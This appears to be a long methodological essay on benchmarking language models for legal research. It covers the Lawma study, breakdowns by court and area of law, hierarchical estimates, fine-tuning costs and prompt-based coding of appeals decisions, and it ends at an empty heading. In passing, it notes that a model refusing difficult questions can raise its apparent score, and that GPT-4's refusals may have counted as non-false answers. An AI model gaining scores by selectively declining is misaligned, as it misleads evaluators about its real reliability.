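Preregistration, which means publishing the tasks of interest before running the models, protects better against selective reporting. In BenGER, Nagl and colleagues found that people who wrote their answers with the help of AI outscored those who wrote without it by 20 points in public law and by 13 to 14 points in civil and criminal law. They had not registered a hypothesis about areas of law, so they reported these figures without testing the differences between areas or claiming that AI helps most in public law.

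The ten highlighted tasks in the Lawma paper come close to being preregistered for the comparison with Claude. The researchers highlighted the same ten in the 2024 version, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so they can't have picked them to make Claude look bad. They could have picked them to favor Lawma over GPT-4, since Lawma won on all ten. But a model that wins on 95% of all tasks would win on all of ten randomly chosen ones about 60% of the time, so this result is no reason for suspicion.

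Preregistration is less useful to a reader whose task is not on the list. That reader's best option may be a hierarchical statistical model, which estimates all the task scores together. It treats each task's true accuracy as a draw from a common distribution and moves scores that are based on little data towards the average.

Suppose a model's task accuracies centre on 80%, and the spread between tasks is such that the average deserves as much weight as 20 extra items, 16 of them right. The estimate for a task with n items is then:

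estimated accuracy = (16 + number right) / (20 + n)

If the model gets 2 out of 5 right, the estimate is 18/25, or 72%, because five items are weak evidence that the task is unusual. If it gets 200 out of 500 right, the estimate is 216/520, or 42%, close to the raw score of 40%. The worst scores in a table often come from the smallest tasks, and this method stops those tasks from dominating the low end of the results.

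*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with two models and three tasks, one of which has few questions. A common resampling method estimated the gap between the models at −5.9 to +1.0 points, which wrongly suggests that they might be equally good. The small task made the average too noisy, and a hierarchical model reduces that task's influence.

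Hierarchical models can also separate tasks that are hard for every model from tasks that are hard for only one. *DEPART* (2026) does this for languages, splitting the variation in scores into a part due to the language and parts that depend on the model or benchmark. The same approach would suit CaselawQA. If every model scores badly on a task, the labels or the question may be flawed, and the low scores are little help in choosing a model.

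However, a hierarchical model can hide the weaknesses that readers look for in task results. If a language model does very badly on a rare kind of case, and the task has only five items, its estimated accuracy will be pulled toward the average, to 72%. The method also assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform the estimates for others, which is doubtful when one task is to identify which circuit decided a case and another is to judge whether the outcome was liberal. Estimating each family of tasks separately would help with dissimilar tasks, but detecting weaknesses on small tasks requires more data.

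For a scholar who needs only one variable, collecting labelled opinions may be easier than making any of these corrections. If two models disagree on 30% of cases, about 230 labelled opinions are enough to detect a ten-point gap in accuracy four times out of five, and many scholars can obtain that many.

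## Breaking results down by court, period and area of law

Researchers can report results for groups of tasks or cases, which gives more detail than one overall average and more precision than 260 separate task scores. The groups often match a choice users face, such as whether to trust a model with appeals decisions. But the groups usually differ in several ways at once, so it can be hard to tell what causes a gap between their scores.

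### GPT-4 and Llama 3 in two courts

In the first version of the Lawma paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give average task scores for each court, measured after the cut in common answers. The last two columns show each model's gain over the constant classifier as a share of the gap between that classifier's score and 100%.

| | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | Room above the floor, Supreme Court | Room above the floor, appeals |
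|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawma 8B | 82.4% | 79.9% | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 59.8% | 63.4% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.1% | 60.3% | 23% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.8% | 44.2% | 2% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.4% | 46.4% | −10% | 5% |
| Constant classifier | 31.5% | 43.5% | 0% | 0% |

Before rounding, GPT-4 leads Llama 3 70B by 12.7 points on Supreme Court tasks and 3.2 points on appeals tasks. There are almost six times as many appeals tasks, so its average lead is 4.5 points when every task counts equally, compared with 7.9 points when each court counts equally. The average on the smaller CaselawQA test set also weights the two courts equally.

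For a scholar who works only with appeals decisions, the relevant figure is the 3.2-point gap rather than either average. That gap is small enough that cost or privacy could determine which model to use, since Llama 3 can run on a university's own computers. In the 2025 revision, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report results with the common cases put back. The two models then tie at 80% on appeals tasks, while GPT-4 still leads 69% to 60% on Supreme Court tasks.

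GPT-4's raw scores are lower on the Supreme Court tasks, but the constant classifier also does much worse on them. GPT-4 closes 41% of the gap between the constant classifier's score and a perfect score on the Supreme Court tasks, compared with 35% on the other court's tasks. Llama 3 70B still does worse on the Supreme Court tasks by this measure, so which court's tasks are harder depends on the model.

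Rescaling also assumes that a perfect reader would score 100% on both courts' tasks. If label errors lowered that maximum to 90% on appeals tasks, GPT-4's rescaled score there would be 43%, and the order of the courts would reverse again. Rescaling each task before averaging could also change the figures, because tasks with high floors would have more influence.

### Why one court looks harder

The appeals tasks and the Supreme Court tasks mostly cover different questions. In more than a quarter of the appeals tasks, the model has to describe the litigants, often with part of the answer already supplied, while in about a third of the Supreme Court tasks it has to identify a narrow legal issue. A model could therefore read both courts' opinions equally well and still get different average scores on the two sets.

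The number of answer options also matters, and 28% of tasks in the whole suite have more than ten. The constant classifier scores low on Supreme Court tasks because the most common answer covers a smaller share of the cases there, which usually happens when a task has many options or its cases are spread evenly across them. Rescaling only partly corrects for the number of options, because choosing among 50 similar options may be harder for a model than choosing between two, even if the most common answer is equally frequent in both tasks.

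Length could also explain some of the gap. About 12% of the opinions have more than 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most that Llama 3 and the standard version of GPT-4 could process at once. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chart the lengths for both courts together, so it isn't clear whether long opinions affect one court's scores more. They could find out by grouping the opinions by length and comparing the courts' scores within each group.

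Four pairs of tasks, each with a similar question from both databases, come closer to a fair comparison. They cover the general area of law, where the case came from, what the court did with the decision below, and whether the outcome was liberal or conservative. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that the tasks in a pair are "less than perfectly comparable".

The two questions about where a case came from are a clear example. In the 2025 task list, the Supreme Court question asks which court's decision the justices reviewed, while the appeals question asks what type of court first decided the case. If a dispute began in a federal district court and then went through a court of appeals, the first question is about the court of appeals and the second is about the district court. Another Supreme Court task in CaselawQA, on where the case originated, would have been a better match for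 the appeals question.

One chart in the revision appears to list the ten highlighted tasks from lowest to highest accuracy for fine-tuned models. If so, the Supreme Court version was easier than the appeals version in three of the four pairs, all except area of law. This would be some evidence against Supreme Court opinions being harder to read, but four pairs are too few to rule out chance, and the answer options differ within pairs.

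A better test would ask a model the same question, with the same answer options, about opinions of similar length from both courts. It would need new labels for at least one court, because each database has its own codebook. Training a model on appeals tasks alone also raises its Supreme Court scores, so the two sets of tasks have something in common.

### When the weights can change the winner

If w is the Supreme Court's share of the total weight, the overall lead of one model over another is:

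overall lead = w × lead on Supreme Court tasks + (1 − w) × lead on appeals tasks

If both leads are positive, the overall lead is positive for every w. GPT-4 therefore beats Llama 3 70B under any weighting of the courts, by between 3.2 and 12.7 points depending on the weights. Lawma 8B likewise beats GPT-4 by between 16.5 and 22.6 points.

Changing how much each court counts can change which of two models scores higher overall only if each model leads on one court's tasks. This is the case for two weaker models in the table, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. Llama leads by 8.4 points on Supreme Court tasks, and Mixtral leads by 2.2 points on appeals tasks. Mixtral scores higher overall if every task counts equally (43.2% to 42.6%), but Llama scores higher if each court counts equally (38.5% to 35.4%). Supreme Court tasks make up about 15% of the suite, and Llama leads overall only when they get more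 than 2.2 / (8.4 + 2.2), or about 21%, of the weight.

Whether Mixtral beats the constant classifier, which ignores the opinion, also depends on the weights. Mixtral scores 1.5 points higher when tasks are weighted equally and 2 points lower when courts are weighted equally. A reader who saw only the overall average could think that Mixtral had learned a little about both courts, but it did worse than the constant classifier on Supreme Court tasks.

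A model that leads another in both courts is certain to lead overall only if both models are scored on the same items, with the same kind of average throughout. A model can lead on the task average in both courts and still trail on the overall item average if a few very large tasks dominate the item average.

Scoring models on different items can also reverse the result. In this invented example, Model B can't process long opinions, so the researchers score it only on the 20 Supreme Court opinions that are short enough.

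| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 60 of 100 right (**60%**) | 11 of 20 right (55%) |
| Appeals courts | 80 of 100 right (**80%**) | 78 of 100 right (78%) |
| All items answered | 140 of 200 right (70%) | 89 of 120 right (**74%**) |

Model A is better in both courts, but Model B has the higher total because it skipped most of the questions from the harder court. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A model that refuses to answer difficult questions can benefit in the same way.

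If unanswered items count as wrong, Model B scores 89 out of 200, or 44.5%. This is the right score for a user who needs an answer for every case. Comparing the models on the 120 items that both answered is a fairer test of reading, but it leaves out the long opinions. A report should state how many items each model answered in each court, so that readers can make either comparison.

### False statements about cases, by court level

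*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) has the best-known breakdown by court. It measured how often models make false statements about real cases, using 5,000 cases from each of three levels, the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. Models had to answer from memory, whereas CaselawQA gives them the opinion. The four models tested, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

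Dahl and colleagues pooled the questions they could check against records and found the fewest false answers about Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases. They worried that the models would be least reliable for the people who most needed them, since most litigants' cases never reach the Supreme Court. The results for individual questions are less consistent. These are the rates of false answers when the prompt included three worked examples.

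| Question | Model | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | GPT-4 | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | GPT-4 | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is the case's citation? | GPT-4 | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What is the case's citation? | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 92% | 94% |

The steep rise in the first row is partly because there are more possible answers for lower courts. The prompt included the case's citation, which names the series of volumes where the opinion appears, and each series covers one level of court. The citation therefore leaves one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district court case. Dahl and colleagues expected the rise for this reason.

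On citations, GPT-4 does best on district court cases, contrary to the overall trend. GPT-3.5 is slightly better than GPT-4 on Supreme Court citations but far worse at the other two court levels.

Refusals may explain part of GPT-4's pattern, because Dahl and colleagues count a refusal as not false. They write that refusals were generally rare and did not substantively affect the findings, but their own results for quotations make this doubtful. GPT-4 gave a false answer only 0.1% of the time when asked, without examples, for a quotation from an appeals opinion. It is very unlikely to have memorized a passage from almost all of 5,000 randomly chosen opinions, so it probably declined in most cases. The rate of false answers was 64% when the prompt included examples. A table with separate columns for right, wrong and declined would have shown how often the model refused.

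Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. On Supreme Court cases, the models erred least often on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and most often on the oldest and newest ones. This suggests that a test made up of famous mid-century cases would make a model look more reliable than it is on recent law.

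Later work on false citations compares generations of models instead of levels of court. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) had models write legal documents and checked whether each cited case existed under the name given. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, but the rate rose again in more recent models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version. It also cites a public count of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

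Each model in this kind of test chooses which cases to cite, so the models are scored on different items. GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, typically ones that other decisions had cited more than 500 times. The cases GPT-4o cited had typically been cited 105 times. GPT-4o had a much lower error rate even though its cases were more obscure, so the raw rates probably understate its improvement. It also cited the most varied set of cases of any model, so a move towards obscure cases doesn't seem to explain why newer models do worse. Nobody seems to have repeated the breakdown by court level with current models.

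### Old law and new law

A citation can be real and still be the wrong law for the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a person who wants to appeal a federal civil judgment in a case involving the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks if the deadline is 30 days. A model could correctly cite the general 30-day rule, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

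Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested language models on a similar problem. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in 2021, but the old law still governs many disputes over earlier events. A court that ruled in 2023 on a guarantee signed in 2016, for example, may have had to apply a repealed statute. The researchers collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old law and half the new.

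Models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then named the provisions that apply. The score is the number of provisions on which the model and the court chose the same version, divided by the number that either chose. A model that finds the right subject but the wrong version gets no credit. Each score below averages four samples of 100 cases.

| Model | Old-law cases | New-law cases | Equal weights |
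|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 84.3% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.7% | 70.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4% | 82.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 41.0% | 68.2% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 32.3% | 71.7% | 52.0% |

All nine models in the main comparison scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. Most of their errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always picked the new law, so it scored high on new-law cases and close to zero on old-law cases. The newer models in the last two rows do better on old law, but there is still a large gap between their scores on the two types of case.

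The ranking of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 depends on how old-law and new-law cases are weighted. Gemini leads by two points when the two kinds count equally, but GPT-5.4 leads once old-law cases make up more than about 58% of the total. The two-point lead is within the margin of error. GPT-5.4's ten-point lead on old law and Gemini's 14-point lead on new law are far outside it, so the breakdown gives clear evidence of a difference that the average almost hides.

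Huang and colleagues chose the equal split, which doesn't match the mix of cases in Chinese courts. Old-law disputes should become rarer, but a lawyer who handles long-running guarantees may still see mostly old-law cases for years and should give them more weight.

The models seemed to have the relevant knowledge. When shown a provision, they identified which version of the law it came from 88% to 100% of the time. Gemini's old-law score rose from 13.5% to 47.4% when it was given a short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law applies retroactively. The same reminder raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 1.4% to 11.3%.

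However, Huang and colleagues tested the reminder only on old-law cases. It could have made models more willing to choose old law in all cases, which would lower their scores on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Luna, tested without the reminder, showed this kind of trade-off when its reasoning effort increased from none to very high. Its old-law score rose from 2.9% to 36.0%, but its new-law score fell from 80.3% to 61.4%. Anyone who tries to fix a weakness in one group of cases should also retest the others.

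### Areas of law in Colombia, Japan and Singapore

In some benchmarks, a breakdown leaves the ranking of models mostly unchanged. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law. The models kept largely the same order in every area, so a user with a tax question would probably choose the same model as one with a family law question. The breakdown would be more useful for deciding in which areas to check a model's answers most carefully.

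On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the models averaged 81% in labour law, 80% in tax and 79% in civil law, but only 71% in administrative and procedural law. These differences are uncertain because only 23 questions covered labour law and 53 covered administrative law.

Averaging over 15 models doesn't solve this problem, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On 31% of the questions, all 15 were right, and when several models missed a question, they usually chose the same wrong answer. Based on the published counts, the share of models that answer a question correctly seems to have a standard deviation of very roughly 28 points across questions. The ten-point gap between labour and administrative law would then have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance. Adding questions would reduce this margin much more than adding models would.

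Some of the administrative questions were also unfair. Two of the ten hardest multiple-choice questions asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given. Leaving out these two questions would raise the average for administrative law from 71% to about 74%.

The ranking of the areas also depends on the type of question. Administrative law scored lowest on written answers too, at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the law of markets, which includes competition and consumer protection, scored highest, at 0.45, after a middling result on multiple choice. Anyone claiming that models are "good at markets law" would need to specify the type of question.

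A breakdown by area can also hide a difference in what the models cite. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the precedents in models' answers were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. The worst subject was criminal procedure, where 41.4% of all citations were wrong. Models may be unusually bad at criminal procedure, or they may cite more precedents there. The average error rates for precedents and statutes would produce the 41.4% figure if about half of the citations were to precedents. Splitting each subject's error rate by type of source would show which explanation is right.

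National benchmarks measure legal ability by country, partly because the same question can have different answers in similar legal systems. Singapore has a common-law system like England's, but *SG-LegalCite* (2026) points out that only Singapore precedents are binding there and foreign ones are merely persuasive. A model could therefore reason well from an English case and still get Singapore law wrong.

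The data company Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a legal reasoning benchmark in November 2026. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) reports results for 19 models on 1,860 scenarios. Without web search, the best model met 69.8% of the mandatory grading criteria and the average was 53.8%. With web search, these figures rose to 77.8% and 63.0%. Scores for stating the correct legal rule were particularly low, at 56.5% even with search.

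These figures can't show whether models know Singapore law better than Colombian law, because the two benchmarks use different questions, models and grading. To measure the effect of the country itself, researchers would need to ask the same models about the same facts under each country's law.

The Singapore test covers ten areas of law, from employment to crime, but the announcement gives no scores by area. Its 1,100 original questions average about 110 per area. If they are spread fairly evenly, one model's score in an area would have a margin of error of roughly nine points or less. That would be precise enough to reveal a serious weakness in, say, family law, but not to distinguish models whose scores differ by a few points.

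## Giving the frontier model a fair test

The Lawma study found that a small specialised model could beat much larger commercial ones at labelling court opinions. The result is convincing for the 260 tasks it covers, but Lawma had been trained on about half a million labelled questions of the same kinds, while the commercial models had only a short set of instructions for each task. How much this difference matters depends on the purpose of the comparison.

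### How the researchers trained Lawma

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a free model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each training example was a court opinion, one question about it and the correct answer, and training made the model more likely to give that answer. The model went through the examples for all 260 tasks three times. This took about 600 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $1,800 at an assumed $3 an hour.

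This training raised the model's score on CaselawQA from 59% to 87%. SaulLM, which had general legal training, scored only 4 points higher than the model it came from. Practice on the tested tasks therefore seems to have mattered much more than exposure to law. Even a version of Lawma with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size, scored 77%, one point below Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A single model could also handle every task. On seven of the ten highlighted tasks, a model trained on all the tasks beat one trained only on that task, probably because many tasks overlap. Training Lawma 8B further on one task at a time helped on only three of the ten.

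### What changed between the two versions

The paper's two versions give different scores for Lawma and different leads over the frontier baseline.

| | 2024 version | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier baseline | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Baseline's score | 63% | 78% |
| Lawma 8B's score | 80% | 87% |
| Lead | 17 points | 9 points |
| Prompt | Give the letter of the answer | Reason step by step, then answer |
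| Main average | By task | By item |
| Starting model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |

In 2024 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also trained a version with 70 billion parameters, which scored 82%. The 2025 revision added the 10,000-item test, which takes half its items from each court. In the revision, the full test is the default but the name CaselawQA refers to the smaller one, so it isn't clear which test produced the 87% and 78%.

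Most of Lawma's seven-point rise comes from averaging by item instead of by task. An appendix to the revision gives an item average of 85.5% for what appears to be the earlier Lawma 8B, which had a task average of 80%. Lawma's lead over the frontier model shrank mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a much better baseline than GPT-4. Step-by-step prompting probably narrowed the lead a little too, since it added 2 to 3 points for the two Llama models the researchers tested it on. The change of average doesn't explain the smaller lead, since Lawma leads the untuned Llama 3 70B by about 22 points by task and 23 by item.

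The two baseline models came out about 20 months apart. Nobody seems to have published CaselawQA scores for any model released after spring 2025, so we don't know whether Lawma still leads. The researchers saw signs that general models were levelling off, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only two points more than Llama 3 405B. But as of December 2026, Lawma's nine-point lead is over a model that is nearly two years old.

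### How many labelled cases a scholar needs

Few scholars have half a million labels, so the researchers tested how many are needed. For each of the ten highlighted tasks, they fine-tuned separate models on 10, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 examples. They used five random draws of examples at each size, which made 10 × 6 × 5 = 300 models.

In the 2024 version, 50 examples were enough to match or beat GPT-4 on six of the ten tasks, 250 were enough on eight, and 1,000 were enough on all ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was harder to match. In the 2025 revision, a few hundred examples were enough to match or beat it on seven tasks, though some of those results are uncertain because Claude was tested on small samples.

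The amount of labelling needed is higher than these figures. The researchers stopped training each model when its results on a separate validation set got worse, and the validation cases need labels too. A scholar would also need labelled cases to check the finished model. Many projects could probably still manage the total, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that a research assistant can label dozens of examples an hour, depending on the task.

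### From one court to the other

The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on the appeals tasks alone, which raised its score on the Supreme Court tasks from 32.8% to 51.6%. On the same tasks, Lawma 8B, which had trained on tasks from both courts, scored 82.4%, and GPT-4, which the researchers had not trained on any of these tasks, scored 59.8%.

The model that had specialised in one court's tasks scored eight points lower than a general model on the other court's tasks. Its score of 51.6% is generous, because that was its peak, reached a fifth of the way through training. The score then fell and levelled off at about 44%. Finding the peak required labelled Supreme Court cases, which a scholar moving to a new court wouldn't have. The researchers note that the best point to stop training could differ for another dataset.

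Training on appeals alone raised the model's score on the Supreme Court tasks by up to 19 points, compared with about 50 for Lawma, so some of what it learned carried over. But the untuned model started only one point above the constant classifier, so part of the gain may have come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions about long opinions from any court.

This experiment qualifies the claim that Lawma beats frontier models "at law". Lawma learned to apply two particular codebooks and would probably need new labels to apply a third.

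### What each side had to work with

The frontier models worked only from their prompts, which closely followed the two codebooks. With 260 tasks and many models, the researchers did not tune the prompts by testing different wordings and keeping the best. They acknowledged in 2024 that wording can make a significant difference on legal tasks.

Training gave Lawma two further advantages. It could infer conventions that the prompt left out or explained badly, including the coders' consistent mistakes. It could also learn how often each answer occurs. The researchers appear to have reduced the share of the most common answers in the training cases as well as the test cases, so Lawma trained on much the same artificial mix of answers as the test used. A model given only a prompt could not learn that, for example, an answer that was very rare in the original data would be correct about half the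 time in the test.

Adding a few examples to the prompt didn't close the gap. GPT-4 averaged 58.4% with three examples and 62.9% with none, although the researchers had to use a different version of GPT-4 to fit the examples in. Fifteen examples helped the smallest Llama models but not Llama 3.3 70B.

*LAMUS* (2026) reports a similar result for a task that sorts sentences from Supreme Court opinions by their role in a legal argument. Accuracy fell from 67% with no examples to 54% with 100 fixed examples, which was worse than always giving the most common answer (62%). Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 76%, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reached 85%. But changing the learning rate, a training setting, could move the fine-tuned model's accuracy by as much as ten points, so careless fine-tuning could erase its lead.

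### Better as sold, after equal adaptation, or for the money

"Which model is better?" can mean at least three things here, and the Lawma study answers only the first of them directly.

A scholar may want to know which model is better as released. In early 2025, Lawma, which is free to download, was better for the variables in the two court databases. The transfer experiment suggests that a frontier model was probably better for almost any other legal task. The difference in training doesn't make this comparison unfair, because a scholar choosing between two finished models has no reason to care how each was trained.

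To test whether small models are inherently better at this work, a researcher needs to give small and frontier models the same help. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the effect of unequal preparation on general benchmarks. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a benchmark asks when training a model. It can make one model look more capable than another that has had less practice, although it isn't cheating in the way that training on the test questions is. To correct for this, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data before comparing them, and much of the apparent advantage of newer models disappeared.

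*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) followed this up by giving 61 models identical training for each of 24 benchmarks. The models' rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt worked on both papers as well as Lawma, so they knew the issue well, but they couldn't apply the remedy to GPT-4 because OpenAI allowed only selected customers to fine-tune it.

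The nearest evidence comes from open models of different sizes. In 2024, Lawma 70B beat Lawma 8B by less than two points, which was not statistically significant. Pythia 1B, a fairly weak model, beat GPT-4 on the appeals tasks after fine-tuning. Replacing it with Llama 3 70B, which was pretrained with 3,000 times as much compute, added only 8.5 points. A frontier model fine-tuned the same way would therefore probably beat Lawma 8B, but not by much. If so, Lawma's lead is evidence that fine-tuning helps, rather than that small models are better at these tasks.

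Comparing a specialised model with the model it came from is another way to isolate the effect of training, but it doesn't show which part of the training helped. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025) makes this point about Thomson, whose developers also trained it on tax and journalism material, so its gains can't all be credited to legal training.

A scholar with a fixed budget has a different problem again, because fine-tuning costs more at the start and less per opinion. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec paid about $3,000 to process their whole collection with an open model, and estimate that it would have cost $50,000 with GPT 5.1 and $120,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The collection has about 512,000 cases, including some from other federal courts, so these figures work out at less than 1 cent, 10 cents and 23 cents per case. The number of opinions at which fine-tuning starts to pay is:

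break-even number = extra labelling cost / saving per opinion

Suppose a scholar needs one variable and must label 350 extra opinions to train a model. If a labeler earns $20 an hour and finishes two dozen opinions in that time, the labeling costs about $290. If the small model saves 9 cents per opinion compared with GPT 5.1, fine-tuning pays off after about 3,200 opinions. The break-even point would probably be higher, because GPT 5.1's 10 cents per opinion covers four prompts that collect dozens of variables. The frontier model is clearly cheaper for a study of 500 opinions, but it is hard to justify for half a million unless it is much more accurate.

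### Better instructions instead of training

The Lawma study left open how well a general model could do with carefully designed instructions. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's June 2026 paper on their database of appeals decisions gives the best available answer. They used Qwen3-235B, an open model Alibaba had released the previous summer, without fine-tuning it.

The main idea was to ask the model for facts and use fixed rules for the final classification. Songer's codebook labels each decision liberal or conservative by who won and the type of case. These rules don't always match ordinary usage. If an environmental group challenges a government regulation, for example, both "the environmental group wins" and "the regulation survives" sound liberal, so a model that applies the ordinary meaning of "liberal" will be inconsistent.

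For each opinion, the first prompt asks for the area of law, the type of each litigant and what the court did with the decision under appeal. A second prompt, written for that area of law, lists the interests that matter under the codebook, such as a taxpayer or an injured person. The model picks one and states whether that party brought the appeal. A short program then works out the label. If a taxpayer appealed and the court reversed the decision, the taxpayer won, and the codebook counts a taxpayer's win as conservative.

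The first prompt also asked the model to choose the label itself, using a table of the codebook's rules. The model's labels matched the human coders' 72.3% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the program's. Using the program to label cases from the same model's answers therefore raised agreement on this variable by about nine points, without any training.

The gain was smaller when Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec followed the Supreme Court codebook and translated the results into Songer's categories. The model's own labels were 74.7% accurate, and the two versions of the fixed rules scored 76.6% and 74.0%. The version that scored 74.0% had worked best with Songer's codebook, so the rules may need to be tested separately for each codebook.

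The two researchers left the model unmodified, but they hand-coded 226 cases and revised their prompts until accuracy on those cases stopped improving. They made further small changes after a trial run on about 5,000 of Songer's cases. About three quarters of his cases played no part in any revision. The prompts came to roughly 6,300 lines of code. A scholar who copies this approach needs fewer labeled cases but a lot of expert time to write the instructions.

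Like the Lawma researchers, they found that adding worked examples to the prompts did not consistently improve performance. They also cite two studies with different results on fine-tuning. Choi found that GPT-4 matched human coders on a simple Supreme Court task and did not benefit from fine-tuning. Halterman and Keith found that models struggled to follow real codebooks from instructions alone and improved substantially with fine-tuning. The difficulty of the codebook may explain the difference.

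### Where the Princeton model fails

The model correctly identified the broad area of law in 90.2% of about 22,700 of Songer's cases. It correctly identified the ideological direction in 81.9% of about 20,700 cases, slightly above the 81.5% reported earlier because the scoring was more lenient. The overall scores depend heavily on a few common areas. In this table, recall is the share of an area's cases that the model assigned to that area.

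| Area of law | Cases | Recall | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 6,132 | 98% | 93% |
| Economic | 11,292 | 94% | 79% |
| Civil rights | 2,157 | 89% | 85% |
| Labour | 1,709 | 77% | 67% |
| First Amendment | 417 | 58% | 72% |
| Due process | 255 | 40% | 80% |
| Miscellaneous | 649 | 30% | 55% |
| Privacy | 55 | 16% | 71% |

Criminal and economic cases make up 77% of the total. If every area counted equally, the model's accuracy on area of law would be 63% instead of 90.2%. A scholar who used the database to find privacy cases would miss five out of six of them, and the model put more than half of them under civil rights.

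The model often got the direction right even when it got the area wrong. In both privacy and civil rights cases, a win for the person claiming the right usually counts as liberal, so confusing the two areas has little effect on the final label. Labour cases were harder because the codebook treats a union's win as liberal whether the union is fighting management or one of its own members, and the model picked the wrong winner in about a fifth of them.

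Individual labels are also less stable than the averages. When Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec ran the same prompts twice on 2,145 early cases, the area of law matched 96.7% of the time, but the direction matched only 80% to 85%. Random errors like these may cancel out in a study of thousands of decisions, but they matter to someone looking up a single case.

### Lawma and the Princeton model side by side

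Both studies report overall accuracy on three of Songer's main variables. The Lawma scores here are adjusted for the reduced share of common answers, so both columns reflect a realistic mix of cases.

| Variable | Lawma 8B | Qwen3-235B with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| General area of law | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| What the court did with the decision below | 91.1% | 87.0% |
| Liberal or conservative outcome | 80.5% | 81.9% |

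Lawma leads by three to four points on two variables and is roughly level on the third. Its average lead over GPT-4 was far larger, at 17 points, but that average covered all 260 tasks and an artificial mix of cases.

The scores are not strictly comparable, partly because about 15% of Songer's cases have two issues, each with its own area and direction. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec gave their model credit for matching either issue, while Lawma had to match a specific one. This helps the Princeton model, but probably not by much, since its category matched only the second issue in about 2% of cases.

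Other differences favour Lawma. Its test cases end in 1988, while the Princeton model's run to 2002, and the Princeton model did worse on area of law in later decades than in the earliest ones. Lawma had also trained on labels by the same team that coded its test cases, so it could learn that team's habits. But it trained on texts of at most about 8,000 tokens, whereas the Princeton model could process all but a handful of opinions in full. Running both models on the same cases with the same scoring would settle most of these questions, but nobody has done so.

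A fairer test would also use labels from a source that neither model had learned to imitate. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec tested their own model this way, using the federal courts' administrative records. The model agreed with the records on the outcome of the appeal 88.9% of the time, compared with 88.3% for Songer's human coders. On the area of law in civil cases, the model scored 87.0% and the coders 85.6%. Some of the model's apparent errors on Songer's labels may therefore be reasonable disagreements. In appeals from government agencies, however, the model matched the records on area of law only 57% of the time, compared with 83% for the coders, because it tended to classify the underlying dispute rather than the regulation.

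In this study's spot checks on samples of about 1,000 cases, the newer frontier models GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed about as well as Qwen3-235B. If that holds up, a stronger model may add little once the instructions are good, perhaps because the remaining errors come from ambiguous rules and disputed labels. But the two researchers don't publish the scores from these checks, and newer frontier models have come out since then.

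I think Lawma's advantage over a well-instructed general model was already small by mid-2026 for common variables like these three. It is unclear whether this holds for the other 200 or so appeals tasks. Many of them concern fine distinctions between types of litigant, for which Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec report much weaker results. When their model correctly classified an appellant as a business, it identified the type of business only 45% of the time.

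### A labour law model that wins on average

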